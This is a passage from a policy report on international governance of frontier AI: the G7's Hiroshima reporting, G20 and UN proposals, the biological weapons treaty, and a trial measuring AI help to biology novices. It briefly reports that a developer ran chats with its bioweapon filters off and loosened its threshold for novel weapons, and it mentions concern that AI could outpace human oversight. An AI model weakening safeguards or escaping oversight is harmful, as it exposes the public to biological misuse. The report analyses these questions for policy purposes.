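An ally that uses a model on an American company's computers can lose access whenever the US government orders it. Euronews' *G7 summit* (2026) called this the American "kill switch". Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told reporters that Europe and Canada could find themselves in "an extremely vulnerable position".

The June order arrived at 11.21 on a Friday night in Paris. A French hospital that relied on Fable to check its computer systems would have lost it over the weekend, with no warning and no French official able to restore it. Anyone attacking the hospital could have carried on with other models. Fable had been on the market for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it that much, but the same order would do far more harm after a year of use.

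Macron responded by warning that American AI companies could lose value if access to their products was repeatedly switched on and off. He said France would put more money into its own industry in case cooperation failed. Bitter expects the other members to pursue both independence and cooperation, and lists programmes in the EU, France, the UK and Italy that are meant to increase independence. Such programmes are slow and expensive, and some of those he lists are for quantum computing. They will not soon give Europe a substitute for the best American models.

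In June the allies had some accidental protection. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so the order also hurt American customers, which gave Washington a reason to settle quickly. This protection may not last. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Once those controls exist, the United States could cut off its allies without affecting its own citizens.

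American officials have hardly addressed the objection. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, said the department had worked "to ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security", Fortune reported. That is an argument for American control, but it gives the allies no assurance about how the United States will use that control. In September the administration again argued that American models were a matter for the United States to decide.

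Some access is better than none, even if it might end. The United States lifted the controls after 18 days and dropped its request about AISI even faster. No government would give up the power to stop a dangerous export, and France would surely want that power over Mistral.

This is a fair defence of the power, but the allies could still ask for limits on its use. The European Commission wants the United States not to discriminate against trusted partners, which would mean treating a bank in Frankfurt like one in Chicago. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to use a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Advance notice would also help, except in an emergency. The G7 could write all three limits into a text, but it would have only political force, and the Trump administration changed its mind about allied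 access twice in four months. It would make sense for an ally to join such a scheme without letting a hospital or a power grid depend on it alone.

### Biology at Evian

The leaders discussed biology at Evian only as natural disease, in one text on cancer and another on the Ebola outbreak. In the Ebola text, the G7 called for vaccines, tests and treatments for a rare strain but did not mention AI or deliberate misuse. The G7 (2026) statement on geopolitical issues opens with Ukraine, and Kirton lists only the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific as its other parts. None of the nine documents is about biological weapons. Kirton's count of three new bodies does not include the bioweapons working group that the UK says it established, although officials could have set it up without the leaders.

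When the leaders addressed frontier AI, they focused almost entirely on cyber security and finance, but these did not displace biology, which was barely on the agenda to begin with. The five health goals that Goheen and Van Nieuwstadt listed for the summit covered the World Health Organization, drug-resistant infections, the pandemic agreement and funding, but not deliberate misuse. The digital ministers had at least acknowledged in May that AI "can be misused for malicious purposes", according to Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online*. The leaders then had to respond to the hacking danger from Mythos, which had already caused a diplomatic quarrel, whereas no AI model had caused one over biology.

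A trusted partners scheme could in principle also cover biology, giving researchers in other countries the kind of access that companies have promised the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab. But wide sharing helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. They can often fix a software flaw within days and send the fix to every user, whereas a vaccine would take months even if the 100 Days Mission succeeded. Each additional user of a model with dangerous biological capabilities therefore adds risk for less defensive benefit. A biology scheme would need to admit fewer users than one for cybersecurity and take advice from pathogen experts, but at Evian the leaders gave the work on AI to finance ministers, central bankers and cyber specialists.

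## The case for moving the work to wider bodies

The G7 can set standards for companies in its member countries and share their best models among allies, but it has no authority over a developer in Hangzhou. If a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model that can help somebody grow a pathogen, people in London and Toronto can download it, whatever the G7 has agreed. A resulting outbreak would also spread beyond the G7 countries. Some people conclude that governments should do the main work in bodies that include China, such as the G20 or the United Nations.

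The London think tank Chatham House supports moving the work to wider bodies, and the British government agrees in part. In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), Chatham House argues that the UK can use its G20 presidency in 2027 to lead on global guardrails against losing control of powerful AI, but needs the support of both the United States and China. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. All the G7 countries belong to it, as do China, India, Brazil and Russia.

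### What China and the others would add

An agreement on frontier models would be more effective if it included China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. An agreement that bound both countries would cover about 90 per cent of that computing power.

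The G7 alone covers nearly as large a share of the computers, at least three quarters. But Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so their products are used more widely than their share of the computers suggests. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes such models as cheap and easy to adopt, and says that foreign systems could become widely embedded in the British economy.

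Although the other 170 or so members of the UN own few large computers, they matter for biosecurity. Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, but somebody could use a downloaded model to work on a pathogen in almost any country with a decent laboratory. That country's government would have to notice and intervene, and it has less reason to enforce rules it had no part in writing.

Chatham House has also criticised the idea of an allied security group. In *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), it took a warning from Anthropic seriously but did not want governments to use it as a pretext to entrench American labs or escalate the rivalry with Beijing. A month later, in *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), it recommended that the UK promote cooperation among middle powers, which have some influence but far less than the United States or China. Singer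 had already called AI safety one of the few openings for cooperation between the UK and China in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI’s Frontier* (2024), when David Lammy, then foreign secretary, visited Beijing in October 2024.

### Burnham's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham, who followed Starmer as prime minister, took the idea to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that he wanted governments to agree on one set of global standards for frontier AI, with the UK as "honest broker". He said that the UK was America's closest ally, had deep ties with the EU, and worked with China, India and Brazil. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that he used the same speech to announce an AI defence partnership with the United States. The partnership may help him in Washington, but it will make it harder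 for the Chinese government to trust the UK as an honest broker.

Other governments had similar ideas. A day earlier, Norway and Finland had launched a call for international control of AI. *Burnham*, in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, reports that more than 20 countries joined it. They included Germany and Canada, so at least two other G7 members supported action beyond the group.

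The government was slow to give details. In October *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. In November Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked the Foreign Office whether its G20 priorities would include the security of AI models, AI-enabled cyber attacks and the protection of national infrastructure. Chris Elmore replied for the department on 27 November that it would put AI "at the heart of our G20 Presidency", but he did not commit to any of the three. He promised full details after the leaders' summit in Miami in December, where the United States hands over the presidency.

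Burnham went further three days later, in front of the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
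- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham was reacting to a letter he had just received from AISI. In a transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister quotes the institute's belief that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". AISI called this highly uncertain. It is particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

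The second guardrail would fill a gap in the Hiroshima Process, whose annual questionnaire does not oblige a developer to report a dangerous test result when it occurs. The third would go beyond the Code of Conduct, especially if, as Burnham suggested, the experts worked inside the AI labs. The text does not name biological weapons, which fall under the fourth guardrail at best. The omission is surprising because the head of MI5 had spoken in October of rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons, as the business committee's report noted.

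### A treaty, a compact or a British law

The business committee, which Byrne chairs, published its report twelve days before the hearing. The committee wants "international cooperation and a convention on AI safety", alongside targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, and criminal penalties for misusing models. In its chapter on the UK's international leadership, it sees "a window of opportunity". It also opened a call for evidence on how the UK could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a global convention.

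A convention is normally a treaty, which binds the countries that ratify it. Burnham has not said what legal force his compact would have, but the G20, like the G7, cannot make law. A compact agreed there would presumably be another political promise unless governments wrote a treaty afterwards.

Most of the committee's report is about Britain. It identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of a legal right for the state to examine models, a duty on developers to report incidents, and a power to halt releases. The government has made closing these gaps a lower priority. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), it wants to agree on common safeguards with other countries before it introduces dedicated AI legislation.

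The committee has the better case, because the UK can legislate at home while it negotiates abroad. Ministers have a respectable reason for wanting to negotiate first, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and a strict British law might persuade them to release their products elsewhere first. But without a law, the UK would be asking the United States and China to accept independent checks that it does not impose on Google DeepMind in London. A British statute would give diplomats a working example, and Parliament could pass it without other countries' agreement.

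### What Washington and Beijing have said

Burnham spoke at the UN hours after Donald Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. On 1 September, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) had already quoted a White House official who said Washington would press the other G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies.

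That day the G20's innovation ministers began a two-day meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, hosted by the U.S. Department of Commerce and the White House science office. They reached consensus on the "Carolina principles" for emerging technology. According to Prokerala's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), the principles are that governments should fund basic research, help bring discoveries to market, apply existing sector rules where appropriate, and write new rules only where a technology raises novel issues. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that all 20 countries had agreed after "an enormous amount of work".

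A group that includes both the United States and China can agree on a text about technology, at least when the aim is growth. The UK will now have to negotiate with governments that have just agreed to prefer existing rules to new ones. The exception for novel issues leaves it an opening, because an AI system that improves itself without human direction would surely count as one.

China also has objections. Jiang Chenghua, a vice-minister of commerce, told the Chapel Hill meeting that the UN should be the main channel for setting AI standards, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. That fits badly with Burnham's plan to have AISI publish draft international standards for discussion at the G20. Jiang also called open source an inherent part of how AI develops, which conflicts with Burnham's fourth guardrail. Burnham wants developers to concentrate their models in the hands of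 good actors, which is impossible if anyone can download them.

China is also building a rival organisation. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. No Western countries and few African ones took part. Experts at a meeting linked to the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, saw it as more for show than a source of clear commitments.

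Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("Coalition of the Willing" for AI, 2026), which relays Politico's account in Greek, describes the diplomatic obstacles to the British plan: American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, disagreements within the government and a very tight timetable. The UK could settle for a coalition that left out the United States, China or both. Without the United States, it would resemble the G7 without its most important member. Middle powers could usefully pool their testing and purchasing, but such a coalition would have little influence over most frontier developers.

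In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), Chatham House conceded that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. In biology, waiting for a crisis would mean waiting for an outbreak. Burnham has already had a small crisis at home, a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he thinks AI tools made possible, but it has not visibly changed any minds abroad.

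### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first international forum on AI to bring all 193 member states together with companies, academics and campaigners. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments' top priority was *capacity-building*, which means help with the equipment, skills and institutions a country needs to use AI. No other group ranked it first, and most of the others put safety first.

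This ranking is understandable from a health minister whose hospitals lack reliable computers. But it means that a universal forum will spend much of its time on access to AI, and that rich countries worried about misuse will probably have to offer help in return for safeguards.

The United States took part only at working level, and its representative spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The UN's scientific panel of 40 experts presented its first report, but its co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. At the Brookings meeting later that month, several participants welcomed the Dialogue as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape the direction of AI governance. Others found the discussion "abstract and high-level". The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

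The session is a poorer source of rules for developers than the G7's Code, though the comparison is a little unfair because the Dialogue lasted two days and G7 ministers had been discussing AI for seven years before they wrote the Code. The UN also put AI and biology together before all 193 governments in Geneva, since biosecurity is, according to Tanner and colleagues, among the risks that the panel's report shares with the separate International AI Safety Report. The G7 leaders had not managed to bring the two subjects together at Evian three weeks earlier.

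### The treaty on biological weapons

The BTWC gives a much longer record of what a wide body can do. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The ban also covers weapons and equipment for delivering these agents and toxins. Members may not help anyone else make such weapons and must outlaw them on their own territory.

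Legality therefore depends on purpose, so a flask of anthrax is legal in a vaccine laboratory but illegal in a weapons programme. This wording remains useful because it covers pathogens designed with AI as well as natural ones. It does not cover the AI model itself, which has many peaceful uses.

The treaty has no inspectors, partly for political reasons. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its soil. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, thought them of limited military value, and did not insist on inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

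Inspection is also technically hard. The same tank can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, and a government can destroy its stocks before a visit and grow more from a single vial. Members nevertheless began to negotiate a system of declarations and visits in 1995, through the Ad Hoc Group. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. Several delegations wanted to carry on, but according to CBW Events, the group needed consensus and stopped work.

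Burnham's third guardrail would face much the same objection, since under it companies would let outsiders examine commercially valuable work. Inspection would be easier in one respect, because frontier developers are few and their data centres are enormous. But a finished model fits on a set of disks, so it is easier to hide than a laboratory.

The treaty's present working group has a more modest task and has still struggled. On 12 December 2025, the last day of its seventh session, it spent nearly all its plenary time on one annex, about a mechanism to help members with peaceful uses of biology. Delegates argued over who should sit on the steering group. When the meeting closed, they had just reached page 21 of a 29-page draft. Only about half of the text had everyone's agreement, and the revised version was four pages longer.

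Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, blames Iran in particular for repeatedly reopening points on which no other delegation agreed with it. A few delegations also wanted consensus for every decision in whatever follows the working group, which would let one country block those decisions too. Russia had objected to the terms on which observers could attend the treaty's annual meetings, and since 2022 members had done little at those meetings beyond setting dates. Guthrie also complained that hardly anyone had asked whether the new mechanism would attract money beyond what members already spent, without which it would be "a paper exercise".

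Members evidently did not settle everything at the eighth session, planned for February 2026, since they were still disputing some of the proposals in July. They could next adopt a package at the review conference in 2027, the same year as the British G20 presidency.

### How much the size of a group explains

Supporters of the G7 would say they predicted this. A wide body has more members who can object, so it takes longer to agree and produces a weaker text.

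They are right that the G7 is faster than wider bodies, at least those that work by consensus. The treaty's working group has spent longer on its report than the G7 spent on the whole Hiroshima Process, and Iran and Russia could not have held up the work in a group of seven like-minded countries. But the G7 works by consensus too, and one of its own members, the US, stopped the inspection system in 2001. The US is now the main opponent of new AI oversight bodies and takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, so working in a smaller group would not help the UK much if the US objected.

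The claim that wider bodies produce weaker texts is harder to defend. The BTWC's ban is categorical and legally binding, and nearly every country has accepted it, while the G7's Code asks developers to devote attention to biological weapons "as appropriate". The treaty's weakness is that nobody checks compliance, but the same is true of the Code. Small membership has not kept the G7's own texts strong either. According to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, the group moved from early enthusiasm about AI to concern about safety and then back to a focus on prosperity. Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' texts from Evian do not mention the Hiroshima Process, although the OECD had relaunched the Process's reporting system less than three weeks before.

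Which countries an agreement most needs depends on the problem. An agreement on frontier models needs the United States and China far more than it needs universal membership, which favours the G20 over the UN. An agreement on pathogens needs nearly every country, and neither kind of forum can replace the BTWC. In both cases a small group can still agree on a plan before a wider body takes it up, as the G7 did with the 100 Days Mission, which the G20 later endorsed.

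The experts at the Brookings meeting doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on particular issues. One of their examples was how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models, and Britain could start there. The United States and China could agree on how to warn each other, and the sites that host the model, if a testing institute in either country found that a freely available model gave real help with a dangerous virus. This would not need a treaty, inspectors or a new oversight body. A warning could not remove copies that people had already downloaded, but it might limit further downloads.

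## Whether voluntary reporting changes what companies do

An agreement with China may take years, but the G7's reporting system already exists, and the case for voluntary standards depends on it. Supporters expect developers to improve their safeguards if they describe them publicly. The published reports can only partly test this, because they show which companies take part and what they are willing to disclose, but not what they would have done without reporting.

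### Who has reported and who has not

Nineteen organisations had reported to the OECD by the end of April 2025. By May 2026 the total had risen to only 25, according to CAIDP. More organisations reported after the OECD launched version 2.0 of its reporting framework that month. At the end of November 2026, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* listed 60 reports from 44 organisations. Sixteen of the first 25 organisations had reported a second time. The other nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not, although more than a year had passed since their first report.

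Much of the growth came from France, which held the G7 presidency. None of the first 25 organisations was French, but French organisations published ten of the 35 reports in 2026. No organisation based in the UK or Italy appears on the list for either year, though Google's reports presumably cover Google DeepMind in London.

Promises to report have not reliably led companies to do so. When version 2.0 launched, the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it. Six months later, about 20 of them had done so. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those that had not.

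Among the leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft reported in both years, and Cohere joined them in 2026. Meta, xAI, Mistral and Nvidia have never reported, although Meta and Mistral sat on the task force that helped shape the questionnaire. Bogen and colleagues found in January 2026 that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on that task force had answered it.

No Chinese developer has reported either, and none is eligible to, because China meets none of the OECD's conditions. Bogen and colleagues want the OECD to admit companies from every country in the Hiroshima Process Friends Group, including 13 countries it currently excludes, such as Indonesia and Nigeria. Chinese companies would remain ineligible because China is not in the group.

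The missing companies include Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, some of the best-known developers of open-weight models. So the reporting system covers most of the leading American companies that keep the weights of their best models private, but few of the companies that publish them.

### What the OECD and the participants found

The OECD analysed the first 20 reports in September 2025. In its announcement of the results, the OECD (2025) said that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated methods" to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help staff to understand how a model behaves. Larger technology firms were generally further ahead. The working paper, *How are AI developers managing risks*, calls its insights preliminary, but a summary on the OECD's website described "a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency". Twenty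 volunteers are too few to establish such a shift, and the OECD has some interest in the scheme's success because it runs the scheme.

Participants mostly describe benefits inside their own organisations. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications mentions capacity-building and better coordination. Bogen and colleagues add that the process can help a company clarify who is responsible for what, find gaps and bring scattered policies together.

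Filling in a voluntary questionnaire might change what a company does, even if nobody outside the company reads the answers. Suppose a compliance officer at a medium-sized firm has to describe how the firm handles AI incidents. She finds that the engineers and the lawyers each thought the other group was responsible, so the firm appoints someone to do it.

This benefit is real but probably smallest at the companies that matter most for biological risk. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards, in September 2023, a month before the G7 leaders published the Code of Conduct. OpenAI published its equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, that December, more than a year before the OECD's form appeared, so neither company could have adopted its policy because of the form. Bogen and colleagues give no example of a safeguard that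 a company added because of the form, and the people who praised the process had chosen to take part.

A company's description of itself can still be useful. It puts a policy on record, so a customer or former employee can point out when the company breaks it, and it lets competitors copy good ideas. But it cannot show that a safeguard works. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned, and that they rarely gave figures such as error rates. A company could write "we red-team our models" whether its testers got past the safeguards in one attempt out of a hundred or in ninety.

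### What developers wrote about biological weapons

The first reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, both published on 15 April 2025, show how much the form could leave out. The table compares the answers on identifying and managing risks in OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) with Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
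|---|---|---|
| Is chemical or biological risk named? | Yes, as a threat to public safety and national security | No |
| Tests | Evaluates chemical and biological capabilities, and links to a study of AI-aided biological threats | Refers readers to its Transparency Hub, a part of its website |
| Thresholds | Two levels, "High" and "Critical", with no definition of either for biology | Refers readers to the Hub |
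| Results | None on biology; refers readers to its system cards | None; refers readers to the Hub and a system card |

*System cards* are the documents that developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities and safety tests.

OpenAI's answers are more informative. A model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before further development. The company also named outside organisations that had tested its models, including the American and British AI institutes. But it did not say in its answers how much help with a pathogen a model would have to give to be rated "High", or whether any model had come close.

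Anthropic answered nearly every question with a sentence directing the reader to a section of its Hub. Most of the exceptions concerned matters such as staff training and its agreement to share information about threats with other developers. A version of the Hub's commitments page states that the company had adopted capability thresholds for CBRN weapons, but Anthropic chose not to copy this information into the G7's form.

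Within weeks, both companies gave more detail in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The survey was also voluntary, but it included questions specifically about biological risk. The institute published the answers in July 2025 as *Indicator Survey Responses*. In its answers, OpenAI said it had given the American government's AI institute early versions of its o3 model to test for cyber and biological capabilities. The British AISI had tested the same model, including for chemical risks.

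OpenAI has a partial excuse, because it released o3 the day after its G7 report appeared. But its next G7 report did not come out until October 2026, when o3 was long out of date.

In May 2025, five weeks after its G7 report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, because the model might help someone develop CBRN weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 36 pages on frontier risks in the accompanying 122-page document, plus a separate 25-page report on the safeguards. The CBRN clause in the Code of Conduct was about this kind of event. Anthropic handled it under its own policy and described it at length in its own documents, but its entry on the OECD's site stayed unchanged for more than sixteen months.

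Linked policies also go out of date. Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a substantially different one in 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*) argued that the change broke promises many people had relied on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company also reworded its threshold for novel weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people who pose a threat, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's models may now give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

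There may be good reasons for the new wording. But a company could tick the box for "dangerous capability thresholds" on the G7's form every year while moving the threshold, and the form would not show the change.

The same article is evidence that voluntary disclosure can be frank. Its main fact, that Anthropic had left its biological filters off for a very large number of contractors' chats, comes from the company's own risk report. In its G7 report, Microsoft also acknowledged "numerous limitations to current approaches to evaluations", a passage quoted in a study of corporate disclosure by Saeri and colleagues, a team led from MIT. However, an admission about the whole field does a company less harm than one about its own filters.

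The first G7 reports added very little about biological weapons to what OpenAI and Anthropic published anyway. Their main advantage was putting answers to the same questions in one place, but Anthropic's links removed most of that advantage. Both companies have since reported again, using a form with more direct questions about thresholds.

### What the largest companies disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic publish much more than most large companies do. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated*, examined 200 of the world's largest listed companies. They took the 100 with the highest market value in December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from the next 900.

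The researchers searched each company's website, added its annual report, and used AI agents to look for anything they had missed. This gave them 539 documents. A search for 165 terms found about 7,000 passages on AI, and a language model sorted these by whether they acknowledged any of 24 kinds of AI risk. People checked the result for every company and every risk. The team also emailed the companies to ask for corrections, and 16 replied.

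Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described at least one *mitigation*, meaning a step to make an AI risk less likely or less harmful. But they rarely gave enough detail for the researchers to tell which risk the step was meant to address. Only 68 acknowledged any AI risk, so at least three described a mitigation without acknowledging a risk. By the study's estimate, 62 per cent of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledged no risk.

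In biology, an outsider can judge whether a company's safeguard is adequate only if the company names the danger it addresses. A company that writes that it "filters harmful content" may mean that its chatbot refuses to insult people, or that a trained classifier blocks questions about making a virus more contagious.

Thirty-five of the 100 companies acknowledged the risk that people could use AI for weapons or cyberattacks. The study counts the two together, so most of the 35 may have had only cyberattacks in mind. Only four acknowledged that AI systems might themselves acquire dangerous capabilities, although a panel of 272 experts had rated this among the most severe risks. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 mentioned discrimination and two mentioned AI that acts against human goals.

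These figures from Saeri and colleagues exclude companies without a stock market listing, which at the time included OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They also exclude documents about individual models, where developers usually publish their biological tests. The finding on mitigations came from an exploratory part of the study. Human reviewers agreed fairly well on whether a company had described a mitigation but poorly on which kind it was, so the team published only the total.

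The study shows that large companies, when left to choose what to publish, tend to describe good practice without saying what it is for. It does not measure how carefully frontier developers test for biological risk, and it was not designed to show whether the G7's form changes behaviour.

Version 2.0 of the form does not correct this. Saeri and colleagues consider it an improvement on the first version, but it has no questions about which risks an organisation is exposed to or which mitigation addresses which risk. They point out that a company could describe its whole process for managing risk "without naming any of the AI risks it faces".

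This would be one of the easier faults to fix. The OECD could add a short table to the form, in which a developer names each severe risk, the safeguard against it, and the test that showed the safeguard worked. For biology, a developer might write "help to a novice in growing a known pathogen", "a classifier that blocks such requests", and "outside testers, March 2026". These entries would not help an attacker, and a blank in the third column would show readers that the company had no such test to report.

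### Outside checks, required reports and the fear of driving companies away

Critics mostly want someone to check companies' answers, or governments to require them. In Tech Policy Press, three Canadian researchers proposed that a council of governments, companies and outside experts review the reports, because even a poor or inaccurate report carries the G7's brand. They also suggested that governments require developers to submit reports, by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding.

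Bogen and colleagues prefer gentler incentives, such as counting a good report in a company's favour when it bids for public contracts. They also suggest that companies update their reports after events such as a large jump in a model's abilities or a serious incident, rather than on fixed dates. Under that rule, Anthropic would have updated its report in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

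The strongest argument for making reporting compulsory is what companies have done under binding rules. The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act both require the most advanced developers to assess severe risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 in response to these laws. It lists CBRN weapons as one of four main risk categories. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* now separates the company's framework for complying with the law from its voluntary policy.

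The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Meta and xAI did so even though they have never filed a G7 report. According to Hersey's *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’* (2025), companies that did file emphasised EU legislation in their reports as an influence on how they govern AI.

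This is good evidence that legal deadlines make companies publish documents, but weaker evidence that they make models safer. Some of these developers had also promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to set thresholds, and their models were becoming more dangerous in any case. The Future of Life Institute thought the new frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who decides. Regulators still have to find out whether companies follow the policies the law requires.

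Saeri and colleagues draw a parallel with climate reporting, which also began as voluntary and inconsistent. Companies later adopted a common format, and some governments then made it compulsory. After the UK required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 per cent relative to European peers. The parallel supports starting with a voluntary form, since somebody has to work out the right questions, but the measured change in behaviour came after the legal requirement. Biological risk is also harder to report than emissions, because companies can interpret "substantial help to a novice" differently, whereas they all measure carbon dioxide in the same units.

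Industry would rather keep reporting voluntary. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) welcomed the form as a way to share good practice "at the discretion of individual organizations". Supporters of voluntary reporting fear that stricter demands would drive companies away. A firm with eight employees, for example, might reasonably decide that a logo on the OECD's website does not justify a week's work. Researchers at the University of Tokyo who interviewed 11 participating organisations met objections when they proposed to rank or score the reports. Bogen and colleagues also warn that requests for too much detail may discourage companies, especially small ones.

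The fear is justified as long as the form remains voluntary. If the OECD asked for test results and published a league table, the companies with the worst results could stop reporting. Meta and xAI have shown that a large developer can stay out with few consequences.

When reporting is a legal duty, a company can avoid it only by leaving the market. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but it stayed in Europe and later published a fuller safety framework like those of other companies. Governments could limit the duty to the few developers of frontier models and keep reporting voluntary for everyone else, including small companies.

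Mandatory reporting also has drawbacks. Lawyers tend to remove frank admissions from documents that a regulator will read, and a public report on biological tests can reveal too much. The usual answer to the second problem is for the company to publish that it tested for a danger and who did the testing, and to send the details to a government body in confidence. The EU and California already require confidential reports of serious incidents, but the UK does not. The Commons business committee wants Parliament to close this and other gaps.

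The evidence favours legally requiring frontier developers to report, with the G7's form as the common format. The G7 cannot impose that requirement, but each of its members could. Until then, public contracts are the quickest way to press companies to report, though they would mainly affect suppliers such as OpenAI and Microsoft, which already do. They would have much less effect on open-weight models, which a laboratory can download without signing a contract.

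## How far AI raises biological risk, and which controls can lower it

A legal duty to report on biological testing is justified only if AI makes an attack more likely, and so is the UK's campaign in the G7. By late 2025, AI models were giving people a lot of help with biological knowledge and planning, but researchers had found much less effect on what novices could do in a laboratory. None of this evidence shows how much more likely an attack has become.

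### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public experiment, held near Boston in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to work with the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

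Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. They received safety training but no other teaching, and had to work out which materials they needed. Their five tasks used a harmless virus to imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks, which was not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

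Both groups of participants rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Those using AI lost confidence in it over the weeks, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

The models may still have made a difference that the trial missed. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is better evidence against a very large effect. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating it as a worst case, because models and users were both likely to improve. However, they supplied the laboratory and materials, which somebody working alone would have had to obtain.

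### What AISI measured

The UK's AISI tests the models themselves as well as the people using them. The UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of work with more than 30 systems. These are its main results for biology:

| Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
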